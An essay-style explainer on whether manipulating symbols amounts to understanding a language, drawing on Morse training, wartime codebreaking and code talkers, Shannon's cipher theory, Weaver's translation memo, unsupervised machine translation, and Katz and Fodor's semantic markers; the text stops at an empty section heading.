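# Does learning to manipulate the symbols of a language amount to understanding it?

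## Learning Morse code and learning a language

Symbol manipulation means producing symbols in response to other symbols according to rules. Telegraph operators, code clerks and computers all do it, often without knowing what the symbols mean. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether enough of it could amount to understanding a language. The modern dispute dates largely from 1980, when the American philosopher John Searle argued that a person could follow written rules for answering questions in Chinese and still understand no Chinese. The dispute now also concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject.

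Both sides of that dispute can agree that an English speaker who learns Morse code has learned a real skill but not a new language.

### A message in Morse

International Morse code pairs each letter and numeral with a pattern of short and long signals, a long one lasting three times as long as a short one. With these thirty-six pairings and a few more for punctuation, an English speaker can send nearly anything she can write. Learning them takes weeks. Schlaffke, Rüther and colleagues (2015), in *From perceptual to lexico‐semantic analysis*, taught twelve letters to eighteen beginners in six sessions over ten days. The beginners started with E, N, O and S and then learned two new letters a session, writing down what they heard at thirty to sixty letters a minute. At two new letters a session, the whole alphabet would take twelve sessions and the numerals another five.

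Their twelve letters are enough for a short railway message:

| Word | Signals, letter by letter |
|---|---|
| TRAIN | – / ·–· / ·– / ·· / –· |
| IS | ·· / ··· |
| ON | ––– / –· |
| TIME | – / ·· / –– / · |

The listener hears one long signal and a pause, and writes T. She hears short, long, short and a pause, and writes R. The pauses matter because a long signal followed immediately by a short one is N, but with a gap between them they are T and E. After thirteen letters she has TRAIN IS ON TIME on her pad, and she has used nine of the thirty-six pairings.

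None of the nine has anything to do with trains. Morse code only let her work out the letters. She understands the message because she already knew English, and she could have read the same words on a postcard.

The rules she followed make up a *symbol-manipulation procedure*, a set of rules for which symbols to produce in response to given symbols. The person or machine applying the rules tells the symbols apart by shape alone. (The "shape" of a sound is its pattern of lengths.) Morse is also a *code*, a mapping from the signs of one system to the signs of another. A *cipher* is a code that works on letters or short groups of letters in order to hide a message. Cryptographers call the message *plaintext* before enciphering and *ciphertext* after. Morse code is not a cipher, because it hides nothing from anyone who looks up the table, and the table is public.

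*Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, without regard to what they mean. A clerk who knew no English could learn that IS may follow TRAIN and that TRAIN may not follow IS ON IS. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean, including what they refer to and what would make a sentence true. TRAIN IS ON TIME is true if the train the sender has in mind is running to its timetable. Philosophers call this the sentence's *truth condition*.

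*Understanding* is hard to define, and much of the later argument is about what it means. For a railway message, a modest definition is enough. The listener understands the message if she knows what it is about and what would make it true, and can use that knowledge, for instance by walking to the platform now rather than in an hour.

### What telegraphers get better at

Skilled operators do more than apply the table quickly. William Lowe Bryan, a psychologist at Indiana University, and Noble Harter, who had worked as a telegrapher, published the classic studies of the skill in 1897 and 1899. For the first, they tested learners weekly and plotted how fast each could send and receive. Sending speed rose quickly and then levelled off, while receiving speed rose slowly, stayed for weeks at a level too low for main-line work, and then rose again.

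In their second study, *The Acquisition of a Hierarchy of Habits* (1899), Bryan and Harter tested a learner every week on unconnected letters, unconnected words, and connected sentences. Speeds on all three rose together at first, but then the scores for letters and words flattened while the score for sentences kept rising. They proposed that a learner first hears letters, later whole words, and later still phrases, and that each level has to become automatic before she has attention to spare for the next. Experts wrote several words behind the instrument, so they had heard the rest of a phrase before they wrote its beginning.

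Fred Keller, who worked on Morse training for the US Army during the Second World War, argued in *The Phantom Plateau* (1958) that later learning curves for receiving mostly failed to show the flat stretch. The gap in speed between copying unconnected letters and copying sentences matters more for the question of understanding, and it doesn't depend on the plateau. The same pairings of signal and letter apply to a random string and to a sentence, so if the learner copies the sentence faster, the extra speed has to come from her English, which lets her guess what is coming. Her English therefore helps her hear the signals as well as understand the message.

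The German study bears indirectly on the separate question of whether an operator takes in what she copies. Schlaffke and colleagues scanned their beginners before and after training while playing them groups of three letters, only some of which spelled German words (*gut*, "good"). In one task the beginners judged only whether the first and last signals had the same length. In the other they judged whether the letters made a word. After training, the word task activated two areas of the left hemisphere that other studies link to reading and word recognition. The length task, which used the same sounds, did not. People who had learned to read the signals could apparently still treat them as mere noises of different lengths when the task required no more.

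That falls well short of showing that a working telegrapher copies without comprehension. The participants were beginners who had learned twelve letters, and a brain scan measures understanding only indirectly. Even the word task is a weak test of meaning, because anyone who had memorised a list of German spellings could pass it. The study is more useful for Schlaffke and colleagues' observation that learning Morse resembles learning to read, since the learner links new patterns to letters and sounds she already knows. A child who learns to read English at six is likewise learning a code for a language she has spoken for years.

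### Knowing the code, knowing the language

If code and language are separate accomplishments, then a person can have either one without the other. War supplies real people for every combination.

According to *The On-The-Roof Gang*, a history from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, the US Navy had only nine men in its Asiatic Fleet in 1928 who could copy Japanese radio signals, all self-taught. That October it opened a school for radio operators in a wooden structure on the roof of its Washington headquarters. The Japanese used their own Morse code, based on *kana*, the signs of Japanese syllabic writing. One class of Marines trained from December 1930 to April 1931. By contrast, officers sent to Tokyo to learn Japanese spent three years there, taking classes while living immersed in Japanese life.

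The operators' equipment shows how little Japanese their work required. NSA (2021) describes a modified typewriter, the RIP-5. When a Japanese clerk sent long, short, short, short, the American operator recognised the pattern for B in his own Morse and struck the B key. The machine printed the kana sign with the same pattern in Japanese Morse. He could transcribe a page of Japanese perfectly without knowing the language or, strictly, recognising a single kana sign. Other people translated the messages. The NSA notes that in the Pacific, women of the Army corps who analysed intercepted messages had picked up a few Japanese words to help them, and passed their results to a linguist.

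The opposite case is Joe Kieyoomia, a Navajo soldier whom the Japanese captured after the fall of the Philippines in 1942. The US Marines were then using Navajo speakers to pass messages by radio. Humanities' *Code Talkers Were America's Secret Weapon in World War II* (2022) describes their code, which had about 450 terms. One to three Navajo words stood for each letter of the English alphabet, so that the men could spell out names. Other terms, many of them based on the behaviour of animals, stood for military equipment that Navajo had no word for.

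Kieyoomia had no training in any of this. In *Neither Navajo captive nor code was broken*, a Deseret News interview he gave at 72, he recalls two Japanese women who brought him Navajo words written in Roman letters and asked what they meant. He told them the words meant bird, turtle and water. The translations were correct but useless without the code, in which the Navajo word for tortoise stood for a tank. His captors made him stand naked in the snow to force him to reveal the code, but he didn't know it. In some later retellings he listens to intercepted broadcasts, but he doesn't describe that in the interview. The account relies on his memory about half a century later, though the animal words he remembered fit the way the code worked.

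| | Knows the code | Does not know the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the language** | Begay, a Navajo code talker: understands the message | Kieyoomia, a Navajo prisoner: understands the words and misses the message |
| **Does not know the language** | US operators copying Japanese kana: every sign right, nothing understood | Kieyoomia's questioners: neither the words nor the message |

National Geographic profiles Begay, who grew up speaking only Navajo with his parents and learned English at a government boarding school at thirteen. He knew what *Nihimá*, "Our Mother", meant to his family and that on the radio it meant America. On the British side, Davies (2023) recalls intercepting German speech as well as German Morse. When she was a girl, her father had taken in a series of Austrian and German refugees as cooks and housemaids.

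The table leaves out that military messages usually had more than one layer of code, so an operator could know one layer and not the next. Lee (2002), in *Radio Spies*, writes that intercept operators could almost never understand what they copied, because the enemy rarely sent in plain language. Not knowing the foreign language was a second obstacle. According to an Army linguist's memoir, republished by HistoryNet, the Japanese army's 1944 code book held 10,000 four-digit groups, each standing for a letter, a word, a phrase or nothing at all, and clerks added random numbers to the groups before sending them. Even an operator with perfect Japanese and perfect kana Morse would have copied down only digits.

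English speakers were in the same position with their own side's messages. Canning (2023), who read Morse off paper tape at an RAF station in Bedfordshire, knew both English and Morse, but she remembers that everything was in code and that nobody in the room knew what it was about. The effect of not knowing the language therefore shows only in messages that were not encrypted, such as a Japanese signal sent in plain kana. The American operator could take down every syllable of such a signal and still not know whether it concerned a battleship or a shipment of rice.

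The work was still difficult and required thought. *The Secret Listeners*, a National Archives talk on the British intercept service, describes how Peter Budd, stationed on the Cocos Islands at eighteen, took down Japanese signals with one ear while tracking submarines by radio bearing with the other. This took a high degree of skill at handling symbols, but not skill in Japanese.

### How a language differs from a code like Morse

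A code doesn't become a language by growing larger. Morse has a few dozen pairings and a language has tens of thousands of words, but the Japanese army's code book had 10,000 entries and was still a code, because each entry stood for a piece of Japanese.

Languages also do not match each other word for word. Baker's *Linguistic differences and language design* gives a Japanese sentence that reads literally as "Taro Hiro Hanako-to self-of picture showed that thinking is" but means that Taro is thinking that Hiro showed pictures of himself to Hanako. In Mohawk, changing the verb's prefixes, without reordering the words, turns "the man gave the baby a blanket" into "the baby gave the man a blanket". A learner who had only a list of paired words would make mistakes in both languages.

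Baker himself draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the differences between languages come down to perhaps ten or twenty basic choices within a grammar that all humans share. Japanese, for example, builds phrases by adding words at the end where English adds them at the beginning. He compares this with a cipher whose general method everyone may know and whose key alone is secret. He cites the Navajo code talkers as evidence that a natural language can work as a cipher, and says the enemy's cryptographers never broke their language. The example is weaker than it looks because the Marines put a code on top of Navajo, and Kieyoomia, a native speaker, could not work out the message. Only part of the secrecy came from Navajo itself. And if Baker is right about grammar, he has shown that one language may be something like a cipher of another, which leaves open what a person's first language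 would be a cipher of.

English words can also be ambiguous. In Morse, once the pauses are in place, each pattern stands for one letter, but the word TRAIN can refer to a railway vehicle, the trailing part of a wedding dress or an instruction to practise. Morse preserves this ambiguity, and the operator doesn't need to notice it, but somebody who wants to understand the message has to work out which meaning is intended.

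Another difference lies in how new sentences are handled, though it is hard to pin down because Morse can handle them too. Morse encodes a new sentence letter by letter, whether or not it makes sense, while a speaker of a language works out what it means from the meanings of its words and the way they fit together. Gwenda Moulton, an Australian naval telegraphist, had a small part of this ability. Barlass and Leikauf record in *Gwenda’s war* that she knew the Japanese signal for a submarine and called out to her superior whenever she heard it, so that direction-finding stations could take a bearing. She knew what that signal stood for and what to do about it, but she could not have told "submarine sighted" from "submarine sunk".

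A speaker who understands the parts of a term may still not know what it means. In August 1945 a colleague brought the linguist in the HistoryNet memoir a decoded message and asked him what a *genshi bakudan* was. He could work out the parts, "atomized bomb", but guessed that the term was probably a garble. The message was about Hiroshima. He knew enough Japanese, but he lacked a fact about the world that almost nobody knew then.

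Context plays a similar role in much more ordinary talk, and philosophers of language disagree about it. In *Linguistic Interpretation and Cognitive Science*, Stainton (2001) describes the "code model", the view that a language is a system of shared rules that fixes what an utterance means before anyone utters it. A code in this sense maps sentences to meanings, whereas Morse code maps signs only to other signs. The model allows for a few facts about the occasion, such as who "I" is and when "now" is. Stainton thinks the model is hopeless in its unrestricted form. Suppose Christopher offers Ben some cake, and Ben answers that it's Passover. Everyone can tell that Ben has refused, but not from the rules of English alone. A listener also has to know something about the holiday, about cake, and about why people give reasons when they decline an offer.

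A restricted version, which covers only what a speaker literally says, has serious defenders. Stainton tests it with an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, in which a thirsty man's friend tells him there is some coke in the fridge. If the only coke in there is a stain on the wall, the friend seems to have said something false, yet nothing in the sentence mentions a drinkable amount. The philosopher Emma Borg answers that the sentence strictly says only that there is some coke, however little, and so it's true. Jason Stanley, another defender, holds that such sentences contain unpronounced parts which the situation fills in. Stainton prefers a mixed view, on which the hearer applies a real set of language rules and then completes the result by general reasoning. He thinks the evidence favours it, partly because some people lose a language while their other abilities survive, but he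 doesn't consider the matter settled. The restricted model is the most favourable of these to the Morse comparison, but even on that model the listener has to find out which train the speaker means.

The last difference matters most. A Morse message encodes text in a language the receiver already understands. The same is true of a message in the Navajo code for a Marine who knows Navajo and English, and of a message in the Japanese code book for a Japanese officer. Decoding ends when the reader reaches that text, but a child learning her first language has no earlier language to decode it into.

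### Is a first language a code for thoughts?

Some philosophers think the child does have something of the kind, which puts her in much the same position as the telegraph learner. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, holds that people can understand words on a page only after "translation, or at least transliteration" into a *language of thought*, an inner system of sentence-like symbols that people think in and don't have to learn. At least some representations in the brain need no such translation. On this view, a child who learns the word "train" pairs a new sound with something she could already think, as the telegraphist pairs one long signal with T.

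The picture is attractive. It explains how a child can learn a first word, since she already has something to attach it to. It also explains how an English sentence and a Japanese one can mean the same thing, since both would correspond to the same inner sentence. And it fits easily with a child's ability to understand sentences she has never heard, provided the inner symbols also combine by rules.

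Its opponents think it mistakes a special case for the general one. Nobody gives the child a table of equivalents. She hears "train" while people talk, point, wait on platforms and complain, and she has to work out the word and much of what it applies to together. She may not have been able to have the thought *on time* before she lived among people who keep timetables. The philosophers whom Stainton groups under the "inference model", with the later Wittgenstein among their predecessors, also see no firm line between knowing what a word means and knowing about the thing. A tourist in Spain who can get orange juice by making the right sounds knows something about Spanish and something about bars, and they doubt that anyone could say where one stops and the other starts. On their view, the child is gaining new abilities, and she has no complete set of thoughts beforehand for her words to encode.

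The disagreement depends on whether a person can have meanings before she has words for them. If she can, English is a large, awkward Morse code, and the explanation of understanding lies in the inner symbols it encodes. If she can't, the comparison with Morse fails, because the telegraph learner understands the code through meanings she already has. Learning to use words must then be part of how a person comes to understand them.

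## A message deciphered by someone who did not know its language

Early in the Second World War, R. E. Gilman, a mathematician at Brown University in Rhode Island, solved a cipher whose message was in a language he could not read. He worked by himself, whereas the US Navy's kana operators learned their code from instructors who already knew it.

William Prager, a colleague at Brown, had made up the message. He was a German applied mathematician who had learned Turkish in Istanbul and took an amateur interest in codes. Gilman had asked him for something to try a new deciphering technique on. Prager wrote a message in Turkish, replaced six Turkish letters with plain ones (ç with c, ş with s and so on), and enciphered the result as a column of five-digit numbers. The next day Gilman brought back a string of letters and said he had apparently failed. The string was Prager's message once it was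 split into words and slightly corrected.

Prager told the story to Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, and Weaver made it famous. Before he did, he checked the details with Prager in four letters between 11 and 23 March 1948 (Weaver and Prager 1948). Prager confirmed the account and added that the cipher was not a simple substitution of one letter for another. As far as he remembered, Gilman had relied on the frequencies of letters and pairs of letters in English. When Weaver asked how long the message was, Prager answered that Gilman had insisted on at least 80 letters and had received closer to 100.

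Sixteen months later Weaver retold the story in a memorandum, *Translation* (1949), giving the message's length as about 100 words. Prager's letter is more reliable, since he wrote the message and was answering a direct question about its length. The difference matters because a hundred words of Turkish would contain several hundred letters, and a longer text is much easier to decipher. Weaver also guessed in the memorandum that the technique used patterns largely independent of any particular language, although Prager had told him that the statistics were English. Both men were relying on memories several years old, and neither recorded the message or the cipher.

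### How counting letters breaks a cipher

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet has one fixed replacement throughout the message. The *key* is the list of 26 pairings. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1), about 4 followed by 26 zeros, which is too many for anyone to try.

A person can break a substitution cipher without knowing the language of the message, because the cipher replaces the letters but preserves their frequencies. In *The Cryptological Origins of Machine Translation*, DuPont traces this use of letter frequencies to al-Kindi, a ninth-century Arabic scholar. Al-Kindi told his readers to rank the symbols of the ciphertext and the letters of ordinary text from most common to least common, then match the two lists. He also used such counts to work out which language a text was in.

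Pairs of letters make the matching more reliable. Suppose that X is the most common letter in a long English ciphertext and that the most common pairs are QM and MX. In English, the most common letter is E and the most common pairs are TH and HE. The two cipher pairs share an M just as TH and HE share an H, and the second pair ends in X. So X is probably E, Q is T and M is H. QMBQ then becomes TH_T, so if it appears often, B is probably A. The codebreaker has to know that THAT is a common string in English, but she doesn't need to know what it means.

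Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, expressed this reasoning in probabilities in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). His example is a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. It has only 26 keys, so the codebreaker can write out all 26 possible plaintexts and look up how common each one is. Shannon opened a book at random and took the letters CREAS, from the middle of *increases*. Shifting each letter three places gives FUHDV. The table shows how likely the leading candidates are after each letter, based on published counts of English letters, pairs and triples. A dash marks a negligible probability.

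| Candidate | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters | 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETGCU | 13% | 9% | – | – | – |
| TIVRJ | 11% | 28% | 17% | – | – |
| LANJB | 3% | 13% | 25% | – | – |
| PERNF | 2% | 8% | 44% | 63% | – |
| CREAS | 3% | 4% | 11% | 37% | 100% |

After four letters the best guess is still wrong. PERN occurs in English words such as *supernatural*, and only the fifth letter rules it out.

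### How much text is enough

Shannon then asked how long a message has to be before only one solution is likely. He called this length the *unicity distance*, and for most ordinary ciphers it is approximately

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the size of the key in bits, or the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one key from all the possible ones. For simple substitution it is log₂(26!), about 88.4 bits. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries fewer because a reader can partly predict it. A U that follows a Q, for example, carries almost none. D, the *redundancy* of the language, is the difference between 4.7 bits and the average for a letter of English. Each letter of ciphertext therefore gives the codebreaker about D bits of evidence about the key, and when the evidence adds up to H(K), about one key is left.

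The answer depends on the estimate of D. A common textbook figure for English is 1.5 bits a letter, which makes D 3.2 and U about 28 letters. If English is only half redundant, D is 2.35 and U is about 38.

Shannon's own figure of about 30 letters contains an error. Working in decimal digits, he took log₁₀(26!) to be about 20 and D to be 0.7. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie noticed the error while preparing an earlier version of the work for release, and Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, gives the correct logarithm as about 27. With Shannon's D, that makes 38 letters. Later in the 1949 paper, however, Shannon used a better method and got about 27 letters. It takes into account that a message of thirty letters rarely contains the whole alphabet, so the codebreaker does not have to find the whole key. Experiments also supported this estimate.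 Messages of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while for messages of 20 it was usually easy to find several.

Prager's hundred letters were thus about three times what a simple substitution needs. His cipher was more complicated, but at 3.2 bits a letter, a hundred letters could in principle determine a 320-bit key, so the story is believable. The formula does, however, assume a codebreaker with unlimited time and the right letter probabilities for the language. Gilman had a day and English letter counts, which could help with Turkish only so far as the two languages use letters with similar frequency. The two are somewhat similar in this respect, since A, E, I, N and R are common in both, and Prager's simplified spelling brought them closer.

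### The plaintext and what it means

Once a codebreaker has more ciphertext than the unicity distance, she can be confident of the plaintext, a string of letters, whether or not she can read it. Shannon (1945) wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, the wartime memorandum behind the published paper, that the meaning of a message matters to the cryptographer "only in its influence on these probabilities", that is, the probabilities of letters and words.

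Gilman recovered the string almost perfectly but did not know that he had, because he could only check whether the result looked like English. A clerk with a table of Turkish letter frequencies, and no other knowledge of Turkish, could have told him that he had probably succeeded, but neither of them would have known what the message was about. Gilman's position was the reverse of Joe Kieyoomia's, since he broke the cipher but did not understand the words.

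Shannon's remark can also support the other side. If meaning influences the probabilities, the probabilities contain some information about meaning. People write THAT more often than THJT because THAT is a word they have a use for. Someone who knew the statistics of a language in enough detail might know a good deal about what its speakers talk about. Weaver's proposal depended on something like this.

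### Weaver's proposal and Wiener's reply

In March 1947, a year before he checked Prager's story, Weaver wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to ask whether a computer could translate. They exchanged three letters on the subject (Weaver and Wiener, 1947). Weaver wrote that when he looked at a Russian article, he told himself that it was "really written in English" and that someone had coded it in strange symbols, which he would now decode.

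Wiener was not persuaded, because he feared that "the boundaries of words in different languages are too vague" and their emotional associations too wide for any mechanical scheme. He mentioned Basic English, a simplified English with a very small vocabulary, in which verbs like *get* have to carry many more meanings than usual. Weaver replied that the problem was only one of size, because a table of 2,000 words and every two-word combination, including *get up* and *get over*, would have about four million entries, which was not a large number for a computer.

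Four million entries would help with expressions missing from the table, but Wiener's objection was that words in the two languages do not cover the same range of meanings. Russian, for instance, has one ordinary word for dark blue, *sinii*, and another for light blue, *goluboi*, and both become *blue* in English. Translating *blue* into Russian means choosing between them, and the English text often gives no basis for the choice. Adding entries doesn't change this. Shannon defined a cipher as a set of reversible operations, so that anyone with the key gets back exactly what the sender wrote, and a dictionary is not reversible in this way.

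Weaver also did not believe that word-for-word substitution would be enough, except perhaps for technical writing. His memorandum quotes a newspaper correspondent's guess at how a machine would begin the 23rd Psalm: "Lord my shepherd no I will lack". Word order causes trouble, and so do words with several meanings. Seen alone, *fast* might mean rapid or motionless. Weaver imagined reading a book through a mask with a slit one word wide, then widening the slit to show N words on either side. With a large enough N, the reader could always tell which meaning was intended, and Weaver proposed finding out by experiment how large N had to be.

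Some historians think the comparison with codebreaking was wrong at a more basic level. According to MT News International's *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999), researchers soon recognised that Weaver had confused deciphering with translating, an easy mistake because the same person often does both. Prager could check Gilman's letters against the Turkish text he had turned into numbers, but a Russian article has no English original to check a translation against. DuPont is kinder to Weaver. He separates decryption, in which someone with the key exactly reverses a cipher, from codebreaking, which is guesswork and can go wrong, and he thinks translation belongs with codebreaking. Medieval Arabic scholars used one word, *at-targama*, for both. DuPont's version is a good description of how a translating program might work, but it does not supply the missing original. Two translators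 can give different but equally good English versions of a Russian sentence, whereas Gilman's letters were either right or wrong.

Weaver had the most confidence in the part of the memorandum about what languages have in common, rather than the part about codes. He compared languages to tall closed towers on a common foundation. People who shout from one tower to another hardly hear each other, but those who go down to the basement can talk easily. Translation from Chinese to Arabic might likewise go down from Chinese to a universal language, "real but as yet undiscovered", and then up into Arabic. He argued that languages should share deep features because all people have much the same brains, vocal organs and elementary needs. His evidence was thin, and included a report that the Chinese words for "to shoot" and "to dismiss" resemble each other, much as English *fire* covers both.

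The universal language in Weaver's basement is related to the language of thought and to Baker's shared grammar. If it exists, a translator who reached it would be doing more than pairing signs with signs, because she would have found what the Russian sentence shares with every sentence that means the same. But Weaver offered no way to reach it. And a universal language would still consist of symbols, so someone would have to know what they stand for, unless they are the kind that, according to Block, need no translation.

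### From paired texts to unpaired ones

Weaver sent the memorandum to some thirty acquaintances, and it prompted the first American research on machine translation. Its statistical part went unused for decades, until an IBM group revived it in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), by Brown, Cocke and colleagues, which credits Weaver with the idea. A longer IBM paper, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), says that others had abandoned it for philosophical and theoretical reasons, and that the computers of 1949 were in any case far too weak.

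The IBM method resembles Shannon's table. Given a French sentence, the program looks for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities: how likely the sentence is as English, and how likely the French is as a translation of it. The first corresponds to the codebreaker's knowledge of the language and the second to the key. But the program estimated the second from a large number of sentences that people had already translated, chiefly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. That is like breaking a cipher with thousands of messages available in both plaintext and ciphertext, whereas Gilman had none.

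In *Deciphering Foreign Language*, Ravi and Knight (2011) returned to Gilman's situation. They treated foreign text as a cipher for English and used no paired texts. Their technique worked only on short, simple sentences or closely related languages. Six years later, two groups got much better results.

The starting point was a dictionary that a program compiled without any bilingual data. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) used *word vectors*, which are lists of numbers, here 300 per word, that a program computes from the words found near each word in a large body of text. This is close to Weaver's slit. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists, so a vocabulary becomes a cloud of points in which *cat* lies near *dog*. The researchers made one cloud from English Wikipedia and another from, say, Italian Wikipedia, with nothing to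 connect them. Then they looked for a rotation that would lay one cloud over the other. Rotating a cloud doesn't change the distances between its points.

To find the rotation, the researchers trained a small network to tell rotated English points from Italian ones, and adjusted the rotation to make the network fail. Once it could hardly separate the two clouds, they roughly overlapped. The researchers then paired frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the clouds and used these pairs as a provisional dictionary. With the dictionary's English vectors in X and its Italian vectors in Y, an exact formula gives the rotation W that brings WX closest to Y. The last step corrected for "hubs", points that lie near so many others that they would turn up as the translation of almost any word.

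The program was tested on 1,500 words for each pair of languages, choosing each translation from 200,000 candidates. Its first choice was right for 83.3% of words translated from Spanish into English, about as good as a version that started with a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs. From English, it was right for 44% of words into Russian and 32.5% into Chinese. The program also translated Esperanto sentences word by word, and it translated *mi* ("I") as "sorry", presumably because the two words appear in similar contexts.

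Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, built sentence translation on top of such a dictionary. Their network began with clumsy word-for-word translations. It then learned to restore sentences after the researchers had dropped some words and slightly shuffled others. It also learned through *back-translation*, in which it translated a sentence into the other language and then had to recover the original from the result. Each round produced better translations to train on in the next. On a standard French–English test, the network matched a conventional system trained on 100,000 paired sentences. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, combined similar tasks and got similar results, scoring 15.6 for French into English on BLEU, a scale of up to 100 that measures overlap with human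 translations. Translation at that level is poor by ordinary standards, but neither group had given its program any translated sentences.

### The similarity that the method needs

Rotating one cloud onto another works only if the clouds have nearly the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that the clouds of different languages generally differ in shape. Even for the ten most common English nouns and their German translations, the patterns of which word lies nearest to which did not match. The researchers also ran Conneau's method on languages not covered in the original paper, and compared it with a version that started from words spelled identically in both languages, such as names.

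| English into | Right, no hints | Right, identical spellings as hints |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

A much larger body of text, 1.7 billion words, made no difference for Finnish. The failures were partly luck, since about one run in ten for the bottom three languages did roughly as well as Turkish. Between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, the method got about 30%. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, measured the same effect across more languages and found that the more distantly related two languages are, the less alike their clouds.

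The texts also have to be alike. Wikipedia articles in different languages cover much the same subjects, and Søgaard and colleagues describe Wikipedia as nearly a paired text. According to *IsoVec* (2022), mapping one cloud onto another works for closely related languages with good texts on matching subjects.

Back-translation has lasted better than rotation. By 2026 researchers were starting from language models that had already learned from many languages and using single-language text to improve them. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) reports training a small model to translate between English and Polish with 100,000 Polish sentences and no paired ones. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, began with a thousand paired sentences for Odia and Swahili and had the model translate unpaired text back and forth. This worked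 better than training the model further on the unpaired text, and in one version it also beat a model with ten times as many pairs. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, put up to a million tokens (words and pieces of words) of examples into a model's prompt and found that some kinds of single-language text could rival paired text. These results test Weaver's idea less cleanly than those of 2017, because a large language model's training text very probably included translations, so "without paired texts" describes only what the researchers added.

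### Whether a match supplies the meaning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, wanted to know whether anyone could translate the calls of whales in this way, and they have a small example that shows what a match consists of. Here are four English sentences and three Welsh ones:

- sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (a kind of small shrimp)
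- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*; *bwytaodd eog bennog*; *bwytaodd siarc eog*

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and *eat* in every English one, so they probably correspond. Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as only *sharks* does. *Eog* shares a sentence with *siarc*, so it should be salmon, and *bennog* is then herring. All of this is roughly right. (*Bwytaodd* is really "ate", but the English sentences have only one tense for it to match.)

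The paper generalises the example to webs of any size and proves a limit on how often the best match will be wrong:

error ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m) )

Here n is the number of items in the English web and r the number in the foreign one, d is the average number of links per item, α measures how far the two webs agree, and m is the number of foreign sentences. The O means "up to a constant factor". As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. The first term does not contain m, so more text does not reduce it. Two parts of the web may have the same shape, and then no number of sentences will distinguish them. Such ambiguities become rare when the webs are dense and agree well. Like Shannon's redundancy, density and agreement are properties the material must have, and the codebreaker's skill cannot make up for their absence.

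With only a few sentences, a match can get the whole subject wrong. Suppose that the English sentences had been *banks pay shops*, *shops pay clerks*, *banks pay banks* and *clerks pay landlords*. The same reasoning would make *siarc* a bank, *eog* a shop and *bwytaodd* "pay", and nothing in the sentences would show the mistake. Back-translation would not expose it either, because a program that consistently turned sharks into banks and banks into sharks would recover every original sentence. Lample and colleagues recognised the general danger that a network could produce a good sentence in the other language which was a bad translation. In practice the main protection is the size of real texts. A longer text would also mention sharks swimming or banks closing on Sundays, and the false match would soon stop fitting.

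That protection is the best argument that matching captures something of meaning. The webs agree because English and Welsh speakers live among the same fish, so a program that finds the right match has used a fact about sharks, even though that fact was available to it only as a pattern among words. Philosophers who hold that a word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other words can say that the program has captured that part of the meaning.

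Goldwasser and colleagues make a more modest claim. They define a correct translation as one that agrees with an imagined "mermaid" fluent in both English and the whales' language. The program only has to give the answers she would. Whoever reads its output must understand English, as the Morse listener did.

Someone who knew neither Welsh nor English could also solve the fish puzzle, because every step depends on which strings turn up together. She would produce a correct list pairing *siarc* with *shark* but, like Gilman, would not know what it was about. If somebody then showed her a shark and told her the English word, she would also know what *siarc* meant.

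## Translating into a language nobody reads

In the early 1960s some linguists and philosophers based a theory of meaning on this kind of pairing. They wanted to explain what English sentences mean by translating each one into an artificial language. The philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor published the proposal in 1963, and Katz developed it with the linguist Paul Postal in 1964. The artificial language's vocabulary consisted of *semantic markers*, which stood for general features such as being human or male, and more specific descriptions in square brackets.

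Katz and Fodor's best-known example was *bachelor*, for which they gave four entries, roughly as follows:

- (Human) (Male) [who has never married]
- (Human) [who has the lowest academic degree]
- (Human) (Male) [young knight serving under another knight]
- (Animal) (Male) [young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season]

Rules then combine the entries for the words of a sentence according to its grammar, and discard combinations that clash. If the entry for *pregnant* rejects anything marked (Male), "The bachelor is pregnant" loses three of its four readings, leaving only the one about somebody with a bachelor's degree. Synonyms get the same markers, an ambiguous expression gets more than one set, and a nonsensical expression gets none. Linguists could check these predictions against the judgements of English speakers.

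The markers look like English words in brackets, but the method would work just as well with numbers. If someone replaced (Human) with 17 and (Male) with 4 throughout, and did the same with the descriptions, the rules would still give four senses for *bachelor* and one for "the bachelor is pregnant". A clerk who saw only the numbers could make every prediction correctly without learning that one of the senses had to do with marriage.

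### Lewis's objection

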